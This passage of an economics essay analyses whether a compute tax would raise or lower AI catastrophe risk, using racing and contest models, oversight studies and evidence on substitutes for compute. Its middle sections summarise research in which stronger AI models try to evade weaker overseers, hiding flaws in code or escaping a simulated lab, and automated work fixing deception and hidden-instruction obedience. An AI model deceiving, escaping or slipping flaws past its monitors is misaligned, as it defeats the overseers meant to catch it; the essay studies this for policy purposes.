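D is positive under those conditions, so the sign depends only on whether θβ exceeds α. This is not a full proof, because it assumes that the developers reach an equilibrium in which they all behave alike.

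The formula also implies that the effect is small. At the starting point of the worked cases, a one percent rise in the price lowers s by about 0.18 percent when θ is 0.5 and raises it by about 0.14 percent when θ is 1.5. Virginia's electricity tax, which adds about 0.9 percent to the cost of compute, would change the chance of disaster by two or three hundredths of a percentage point. A 17.5 percent increase, the most that the chip tariff could add without its data center exemption, would change it by less than half a percentage point. Other parameter values would give different results, but with these the price would have to nearly double to change the risk by two percentage points.

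In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen similarly concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks subsidies or taxes that depend on what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

### How safety work responds to compute

β has the most evidence behind it of the parameters that decide the direction. Neural network performance tends to follow a power law in compute, which is why Jensen and colleagues chose that form. Gan and Tadepalli use elasticities of 0.5 and 0.45 for research, which are close to the 0.5 in the worked cases, but they describe how fast capability advances, not the performance that wins a contest.

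Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence for the value of α. They cite work showing that helpful and harmless behavior improve at similar rates as language models get larger, which would suggest that α and β are about equal and the threshold is near 1. But that work compares larger models with smaller ones, whereas α should measure how much safer a developer's systems become when its safety researchers get more compute.

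Gan assumes that safety learning responds less to compute. In his reference case, half of it needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns from studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and for small changes the elasticity is 0.25. If α were 0.25 and β were 0.5, the threshold for θ would drop from 1 to 0.5, and a higher price would be more likely to help. But Gan chose these values without measuring them, and he defines learning by how much it reduces later risk, so the 0.25 can't be substituted directly for α. He also makes learning depend on safety's share of compute and not on the amount, so a uniform cut wouldn't slow safety research at all. That assumption seems to understate the harm a tax could do to safety research.

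Some of the best recent evidence on what safety experiments need comes from automating them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that search for training methods to fix one failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote up a method, used it to train a small open model, and tested the model's safety. For each failure, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

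The experiments needed very little computation. Each of the 1,601 methods got one H200 chip for about half an hour, for a total of roughly 800 chip-hours of training, which a data center with 100,000 such chips could finish in half a minute. Larger training sets didn't raise the scores. Sharing results seemed to matter more. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's findings, the improvement on one failure fell from 23 to 17 percent of the possible gain, though they ran each version only once.

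Anthropic reports that these agents also outperformed human researchers on the same tests, closing 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 percent for the researchers. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts, so the comparison overstates the agents' advantage.

A line of research can use few chips and still double its output whenever its compute doubles, so the small bill does not show that α is small. To estimate α from these experiments, someone would have to run the same search with several compute budgets and compare how safe the resulting models were.

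The tests also cover only failures that are easy to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so finding and fixing them takes many long runs. Such safety research would use far more compute, and they expect it might also progress more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

### How much harder stronger systems are to make safe

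The value of θ matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Chen and colleagues give one reason to think it might be low. The methods their agents found still worked, with no further search, on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they were developed on. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and brought that version's alignment score to 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full training. If fixes carry over to stronger models this easily, performance can rise without safety falling much.

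Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used four games to study how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. In each game, one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. The researchers compared each model's skill in the game with its general ability, using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate before a judge, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent when the task was to spot a hidden flaw in a program, and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape from a lab. The success rates were even lower when the stronger system was further ahead.

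Engels and colleagues don't estimate θ, but one can calculate it from their games. In the Elo system, the odds that one player beats another depend on the difference between their ratings. Treating performance as 10^(rating/400) turns that difference into a ratio of performances, and the odds of winning the prize in Jensen and colleagues' contest depend on the same kind of ratio. If an attacker gains m points in a game for every point of general ability, and the overseer stays the same, then each one percent of extra performance lowers the odds of successful oversight by about m percent, so θ equals m. If the overseer improves too, θ is m minus the overseer's own gain per point.

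By this translation, θ varies widely between tasks. In the debates and simulated escapes, more capable attackers did hardly any better, so θ is near zero. In Mafia, attackers improved with general ability but overseers improved faster, so θ is positive if the overseer stays at its old level and negative if its general ability rises with the attacker's. Hiding flaws in programs was the worrying case, because attackers gained much more from general ability than overseers did. But the stronger models were better at writing flawed programs that ran properly, not at concealing the flaws.

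Games between chatbots are very different from a real disaster, and how their results carry over depends on whether a developer can trust a more capable overseer. A developer that can't trust its newest model to supervise has to rely on an older one, which raises θ. Of the four tasks, the one in which attackers gained most is also the closest to the work that AI agents do inside AI companies, so I don't find the average very reassuring.

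The cost of safety could also grow more slowly than performance if only a few tasks are dangerous. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* gives an example in which safeguards make 0.1 percent of an AI system's actions a hundred times as expensive, which adds only about 10 percent to the total cost. A developer could then keep a much more capable system safe by spending heavily on a few actions. This works only if someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance and the danger isn't spread across thousands of ordinary ones.

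This evidence leaves open whether θ is above or below α/β. The results that carry over to larger models and the debate results suggest it is below, in which case a higher price would make disaster more likely. The hidden flaws, and the possibility that new failures appear only in the most capable systems, suggest it is above.

### Researchers as well as chips

Jensen and colleagues treat compute as the only input, partly for simplicity and partly because developers can adjust their compute faster than their staff. Safety work also needs people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes the capacity to oversee AI research as a combination of expertise, human labor and monitoring tools, and notes that a company may have this capacity but not use it because of cost or negligence.

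Adding researchers to the safety formula doesn't change the condition as long as their number stays the same, but α now measures how safety responds to compute with a fixed staff. If a shortage of people holds safety research back, extra chips achieve little and α is low. With θ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, a rise in the price of compute makes disaster more likely if α is 0.5, but less likely if α is 0.25. So in this model too, safety research's reliance on people strengthens the case for a compute tax.

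Automation could remove that advantage. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one of their agents at about $4 an hour, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $18,000 on 800 hours of automated research, or $22 an hour including the cost of training models. Nearly all of that money goes to compute. A 10 percent rise in the price of compute would still add almost nothing to the bill, and no developer would stop the work over it. But if agents come to do most safety research, its output will depend on how many of them a developer can run at once, and both α and the threshold for θ will rise.

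How far this has gone inside companies is unclear. Anthropic published a 12 percent figure beside its safety share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes that figure as the portion of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, not safety's share within that research. If that is right, AI-driven research used only about an eighth of the company's research compute in July 2026.

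In the model, safety work holds back performance only by using up compute. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the winning methods also made the small models somewhat worse at following instructions. Each drop was within the margin of error for its test, but scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### Prizes that depend on safety or performance

The prize in the model is worth the same no matter how good or safe the winner is. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) instead describes a market in which a provider can charge more for a safer AI model, because the businesses that build on it bear some of the costs when it misbehaves.

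Even a modest reward of this kind changes the split considerably. If improving s by one percent raises the value of the prize by 0.1 percent, developers with odds of 9 in the θ = 0.5 case would choose a safety share of 33 percent instead of 18. The reward doesn't alter the returns to scale, so it gives no reason to expect the effect of a price rise to change direction. The example suggests that making customers care about safety could move the safety share much more than a tax on compute would, though customers may not pay to prevent a disaster that mostly harms other people.

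The prize might also grow with performance. With a fixed prize, developers in the worked cases spend almost the same amount on compute after its price doubles, so they buy about half as much. If the prize grew in proportion to performance, doubling the price would cut their compute to about a quarter. The same tax would then have a much larger scale effect, whether that effect improved or worsened safety.

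### One decision or many

In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers choose once and the model ends after the contest, whereas real developers keep going. Newer models follow developers over time. One of these, in Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), spreads the race over a whole period of rapid AI progress, so safety knowledge can build up between advances.

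In the θ = 1.5 case, looking at a single period makes a price rise seem better than it is. The chance of disaster fell even though developers cut their safety compute by 56 percent, because performance was also 29 percent lower. If they later regain the original performance through better algorithms but don't restore the safety compute, their odds would be about 6, worse than the 9 they started with, and the chance of disaster would be 27 percent instead of 19. The reduction in risk lasts only while performance stays down, unless safety research catches up in the meantime.

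## Add competition between developers

When compute becomes more expensive, a developer may slow down and test its models for longer. If it does so alone, it alone suffers the losses: its products arrive later, and a rival is more likely to lead the market. Most of the safety benefit goes to others, since a disaster at any one developer would also hurt its rivals and the public. Rivals may slow down too, or they may see a chance to get ahead, and their response can matter more than what the first developer did.

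### When developers pay different prices

The previous section's rule that a price rise helps only if θ exceeds α/β applies to identical developers who pay the same price. Jensen and colleagues also solved their model for two developers who pay different prices for compute, keeping one developer's price fixed and gradually lowering the other's. Unless θ is low, the first discounts make a disaster more likely. But as the favored developer's price approaches zero, so does the chance of disaster. Its rival can then hardly compete, so the favored developer no longer has to push as hard for performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

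This result holds only if a disaster harms the developers beyond depriving them of the prize. Otherwise, a rival with almost no chance of winning would have little reason to be careful. The prize must also be fixed, because if a stronger system is worth more, the favored developer has a reason to keep improving performance even when no rival is close.

A tax exemption creates the same price differences as a subsidy. If a tax doubles the price of compute, an exempt developer pays half what its taxed rival pays. The table applies this to the two worked cases from the previous section, in which two identical developers start with a 19 percent chance of disaster.

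| Who pays the doubled price | Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| One developer | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| Both | 21.1% | 17.5% |

Exempting one developer cancels a little under half of the tax's effect, whether that effect was good or bad. It also raises the exempt developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 57 or 58 percent.

Real developers aren't identical. Jensen and colleagues modeled two developers, one of which gets twice the performance from the same compute, and halved the price of compute for one or the other. If either developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, it is safer to give the discount to the less productive one. Safety then reduces performance only slightly, so evenly matched developers both stay careful, whereas a wider gap pushes the one behind to neglect safety. At moderately high values of θ, it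 is safer to give the discount to the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it. At the highest values they tried, a discount for either developer was worse than no discount. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to give the discount to the more productive developer whenever θ is above −1, which excludes only cases where safety rises faster than performance.

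In the model, favoring the developer that takes safety most seriously reliably improves safety only if the winner alone can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enormously about how hard safety is to achieve. It can backfire if the disagreement is smaller, or if the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more in a disaster. Such a developer won't cut safety much when it falls behind, but its less worried rival will, so helping the rival is often safer.

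Many taxes favor small companies, as Senator Wyden's thresholds and the chip tariff's exemption for startups do. If the largest developers are also the most productive, such provisions narrow their lead. That hurts safety when θ is high, but it can help when θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster. The model keeps the number of developers fixed, so it leaves out the newcomers a threshold might attract and the companies that might split up to stay below it.

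### Why racing developers go faster than they would together

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the pressure to hurry. Three developers each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research and keep to it until AI outperforms the top human experts. Safety research gets 5 percent of compute, and the rest serves customers. A disaster at any developer wipes out the value of all three. If there is no disaster, each has a business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving first makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

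Going slower gives safety research more time before each advance. Gan calls the resulting benefit the value of a month, V. It measures how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly risks of disaster. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, so V must be about 8.3 percent a month.

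Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer, V has to be only 0.25 percent. All developers arrive later together, so nobody's odds of winning the prize change and the only loss is from the wait. V has to be higher when developers race, for two reasons. A developer that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the danger to its own, which turns r into 3r. Speeding up also improves its chance at the prize and reduces its rivals' chances.

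| | Capability research | Time to finish | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% of compute | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 percent share.) The contest and developers' undercounting of hazard reinforce each other. Because a developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, every reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to that hazard. The share of the problem due to the contest therefore depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common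 rule, but removing it once developers already count all their hazard closes only the last 39 percent.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the three developers and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing developers would use half their compute for capability research. The model therefore can't prove that real developers race for the prize, but it does show that impatience and shared hazard alone would not produce a race this fast. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less than half of the gap, averaged over the two orders.

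### More safety research without a speed limit

Gan also tried raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of disaster fell only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent while developers kept racing, but it fell to 4.1 percent when they also followed a common rule on speed.

One reason is diminishing returns, since multiplying the safety share by five makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast in this model. The other is that developers respond by racing harder. Once development is safer, a month of delay prevents less harm, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, which is everything left after safety, and finish in about 16 months. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that the chance of disaster would have fallen to about 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent of compute, so racing harder cancels roughly a quarter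 of the gain. The model probably overstates this effect, because its developers lose nothing by cutting off their customers, whereas real developers need the revenue.

The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It commits each company to internal safety controls, a team that makes sure they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops. In Gan's racing model, it doesn't slow the race, because a developer gains as much from speeding up as before. The audits could still reduce risk by prompting more safety research, but developers would offset some of that reduction by going faster. Gan doesn't model how well the audits work.

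A promise by one developer to slow down would also achieve little by itself. If one of the three cut its research share to the level under the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster would fall to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves.

### Whether a uniform tax acts like a common rule

A uniform tax resembles a common rule in that it applies to every developer, so none falls behind a rival by complying. But the tax lets each developer choose how much capability research to do, which a common rule would fix, and it doesn't reduce the reward for being first.

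Gan doesn't model a tax, but his equations imply that taking away a fifth of every developer's compute would not slow the race. The speed of capability research depends on how much compute it gets, and the rewards haven't changed, so each developer still wants to spend 50 units on capability research. With 80 units in total instead of 100, it does this by leaving less compute for customers. The race still takes 18 months, and because safety research keeps its 5 percent share, the chance of disaster is still 75 percent. A tax would slow these developers only if it removed more than about 47 percent of their compute, because by then they would have no customer compute left to take.

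As before, the result is extreme because losing customers costs these developers nothing. They also don't pay for compute, so a tax can make it scarcer but can't make speed more expensive. To get developers to choose the common-rule pace on their own, a charge on speed would have to cost each of them, per month gained, about 2.7 percent of the value it expects to end up with. If that value is $500 billion, the charge is about $13 billion per month gained, more than twenty times what Virginia's electricity tax can raise in a year.

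A uniform slowdown has more effect in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a full stop) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that manage AI, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if either firm goes above the threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate a and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate b.

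In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant h whenever a firm is above the threshold. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain pacing, which means advancing together no faster than safety.
- If h is between that value and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing isn't, because a firm would do better to slow down even while its rival raced.

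In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, yet either will race if it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh don't study a tax either, but one can represent it as a lower top speed m, which replaces the 1 in both cutoffs. If a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms can't sustain pacing when h is 0.45. If a tax lowers the top speed to 0.8 and safety progress continues as before, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing becomes possible at the same h. It stays possible if safety progress also slows by a fifth, to 0.4. But if safety progress drops to 0.3, the cutoffs return to 0.5 and 1, and the firms again can't sustain pacing. A uniform tax therefore weakens the incentive to race if it narrows the gap between the top speed of capability research and the speed of safety progress. With the research elasticity of one half that Gan assumes, lowering the top speed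 by a fifth would require a 36 percent cut in research compute.

Even when pacing is possible, a firm will pace only if it trusts that its rival is pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress undermines this trust. If firms can keep new models secret for a time L before releasing them, a firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. With g at 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. A tax collector's records would help less, since they would show how much compute a rival uses but not what it has built. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition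 in which each waits for the other to quit.

### How the number of developers matters

A tax can also change how many developers are competing. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of disaster from 75 to 53 percent, about as much as giving safety research 25 percent of everyone's compute. Going from three to four raises it to 81 percent. These figures hold the industry's total hazard at a given pace constant regardless of the number of developers, so they reflect only the change in competitive pressure.

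*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting the same resources among more firms moves resources from safety toward speed. In the paper's model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI proves catastrophic once built depends on the size of the market. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

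The effect of resources on risk also reverses at that critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can put them into safety as well as speed. A compute tax would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous. With many firms, a tax could both delay AGI and make it safer. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Nobody has estimated the critical number for the real industry, so the handful of leading developers could be above or below it.

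The models differ on what one developer can achieve by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's model, when one developer holds back slightly, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of each developer's business, but speed up if it is small.

### How people behaved in a simulated race

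These models all assume that developers calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. The 338 online participants, in 172 pairs, each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player further ahead at the end won a large prize.

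Players who won or tied could lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability rose with the share of rounds in which they chose the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but they found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

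The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 percent. Falling behind had a weaker effect. If both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers left how each player had begun the race out of the analysis. The effect also seems to reverse for players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, especially since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

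The experiment is a weak guide to what companies would do. Companies have boards, regulators and reputations, and their races last for years. An unsafe choice in the game endangered only the player who made it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone else. Every player also had a rival and the same prize to win, so the results can't show how much more carefully people would have played with less competition. The results do fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where each side races if it expects the other to. A test closer to a compute tax would shorten the safe and unsafe steps by the same proportion, leaving unsafe development 50% faster than safe development, and show whether players still became more careful.

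## Check what developers can use in place of compute

A developer that must keep up with its rivals may look for ways to reach the same capability with less compute. It can hire more researchers to choose experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them. It can buy better training data, or replace a large general model with a small one trained for a single job. It can also improve its algorithms so that each operation achieves more. The easier these substitutions are, the less a tax slows capability research, even if the developer pays the tax in full.

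### Two laboratories with a fifth less compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing developer raises its ratio of labor to compute when compute becomes one percent more expensive relative to labor. Above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes; below 1, complements. A standard formula for research effort, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

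effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/e

K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and e is the elasticity. Both inputs equal 1 before the tax.

Suppose the tax removes 20 percent of a laboratory's compute. If the elasticity is zero, every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, so a fifth of the ideas go untested and hiring doesn't help. If the elasticity is 2.58, effort falls by only 10 percent, and 22 percent more labor would make up the loss.

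| Elasticity | Effort after a 20% cut, same staff | Extra labor needed to restore it | Effort after an 80% cut, same staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | No amount is enough | −80% |
| 0.5 | −11% | 33% | −67% |
| 1 | −11% | 25% | −55% |
| 2.58 | −10% | 22% | −46% |

If the cut is modest and the staff is fixed, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is close to zero, and the weight on compute matters more. The elasticity becomes important when the cut is large or the developer can hire. Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 on compute comes from a formula with an elasticity of exactly 1.

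### Why the estimates disagree

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Comparing the two changes gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labor are strong substitutes.

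They then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as the price of an operation fell. With this measure, the estimate is −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements.

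What developers can use in place of compute depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to large models. If they do, researchers can save many operations by planning carefully. Otherwise, researchers need tests at nearly full scale. Even then, a tax might not slow the search for better algorithms. If it cuts both research compute and the largest training runs by a fifth, the developer can run as many near-full-scale experiments as before, because full scale is now smaller. The finished models would still be trained with less compute.

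The data aren't good enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-full-scale experiments constant. The regression behind the −0.10 therefore only tests whether companies employed fewer people, for a given amount of training compute, when staff were expensive relative to compute. They didn't, but this is little evidence about experiments, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The 2.58 is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89, just on the complements side, with another way of calculating compute costs.

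Later work hasn't produced a better number. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the estimates inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor but, by design, leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A government considering a tax could take a cheaper approach now by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

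### What expensive energy did to invention

The elasticity describes how developers combine the inputs they have, but a higher price can also change what people invent. When an input becomes more expensive, inventions that save it become more valuable. Economists call this induced innovation, and the best evidence for it comes from energy.

Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, tracked American patents in 11 energy technologies from 1970 to 1994 and accounted for how useful each field's existing knowledge was. In the long run, a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased these technologies' share of patents by about 3.5 percent. More than half of the response came within five years.

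Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied car patents in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They calculated the fuel price each company faced by averaging fuel prices across countries, weighted by where the company had patented before. A 10 percent higher fuel price led to about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had already worked on.

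The European carbon market covers only industrial sites above certain sizes, so it regulates some companies but not other, similar ones. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared the two groups in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*. The market raised low-carbon patenting by as much as 10 percent among regulated companies without reducing their other patenting. Because the market regulated few of Europe's inventors, this added only about 1 percent to Europe's low-carbon patents.

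A rough calculation shows what responses of this size would mean for AI. If developers keep their spending constant, a 25 percent rise in the price of compute cuts their use of it by 20 percent. Inventive effort on saving compute would rise by 8 percent with Popp's elasticity and by 24 percent with the elasticity for clean cars. But having 20 percent less compute for experiments would slow research on saving compute by about 11 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 1. The net effect would be 3 percent slower progress in efficiency with Popp's elasticity and 11 percent faster progress with the elasticity for clean cars.

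These figures probably overstate how much a compute tax would encourage developers to find ways to use less compute. Patent counts don't measure how much each invention saves, and the response takes years. AI companies already devote much of their research to getting more from each chip, so they have less left to redirect than energy companies had.

### Efficient algorithms are not like clean cars

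Expensive fuel encourages people to invent better electric cars, which reduce the harm because they emit less carbon per mile. But an algorithm that trains the same model with half the compute leaves the model just as dangerous and lets more people afford to train it.

Algorithmic efficiency usually means how little training compute a given capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that it improves threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and between 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process. At the threefold rate, a model that now needs ten times a reporting rule's compute threshold will need less than the threshold in about two years. Any extra efficiency that a tax induces makes this happen sooner. Developers who never paid the tax also gain that efficiency once the method is published or an employee takes it elsewhere.

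Efficiency gains can also improve safety. In the model from Jensen and colleagues, an algorithm that makes compute more productive for every use has the same effect as a fall in the price of compute. If a tax prompts efficiency gains that fully offset it, the chance of disaster returns to its pre-tax level. The result differs when only one use becomes more efficient. In the two worked cases, which start with a 19 percent chance of disaster, making capability compute 10 percent more productive raises the chance to about 19.5 percent when θ is 0.5 and 20.3 percent when θ is 1.5. Making safety compute 10 percent more productive lowers it to about 18 percent in both cases.

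Developers have more incentive to save compute on capability research than on safety. Gan's reference developer uses ten times as much compute for capability research as for safety, so a method that saves 1 percent of its capability compute is worth ten times as much as one that saves 1 percent of its safety compute. Many improvements, such as faster training software, reduce the compute needed for both. A developer that spends a lot on monitoring also has reason to invent cheaper monitors, although it could save the same money by monitoring less.

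### Algorithmic progress may need large computers

Developers might not be able to replace compute with efficiency for long. According to Cunningham and colleagues, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining efficiency improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore helps only developers that keep building bigger models.

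Cunningham and colleagues use two formulas to illustrate how far better algorithms can replace compute. The usual formula for capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage of compute. The extreme alternative multiplies T by whichever of A and T is smaller. If both start at 100, doubling A doesn't raise capability under this alternative, because the developer lacks the compute to exploit it. A 20 percent cut in T lowers capability by 20 percent under the usual formula and by 36 percent under the alternative.

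The bias toward large scale may be a case of induced innovation. Researchers who expected more compute every year had little reason to look for methods that excel on small computers. A lasting tax would give them that reason, as scarcity already has for Chinese developers. So a forecast based on the past ten years, when compute grew quickly, could underestimate what developers would find once it stopped growing.

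### When the researchers also run on chips

Developers can get around the tax by using human researchers, whose thinking doesn't use compute, but not by using AI researchers, which run on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but remains much weaker at choosing goals. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

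If AI did all the research labor, a 20 percent cut in compute could reduce both labor and experiments by 20 percent. In the formula above, effort would then also fall by 20 percent, whatever the elasticity. A developer could still move chips from experiments to AI researchers, but the tax raises the cost of both equally, so it adds no reason to do so. Developers would rarely save money by going back to human researchers. At the hourly rates Chen and colleagues reported, compute would have to become almost forty times as expensive before a person cost less than an agent.

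The strongest evidence on how far this has gone is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

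In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires research labor to speed up roughly tenfold. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labor must speed up by the square of that figure, or up to ninefold. Cotra's estimate is slightly higher because it allows for ideas becoming harder to find. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

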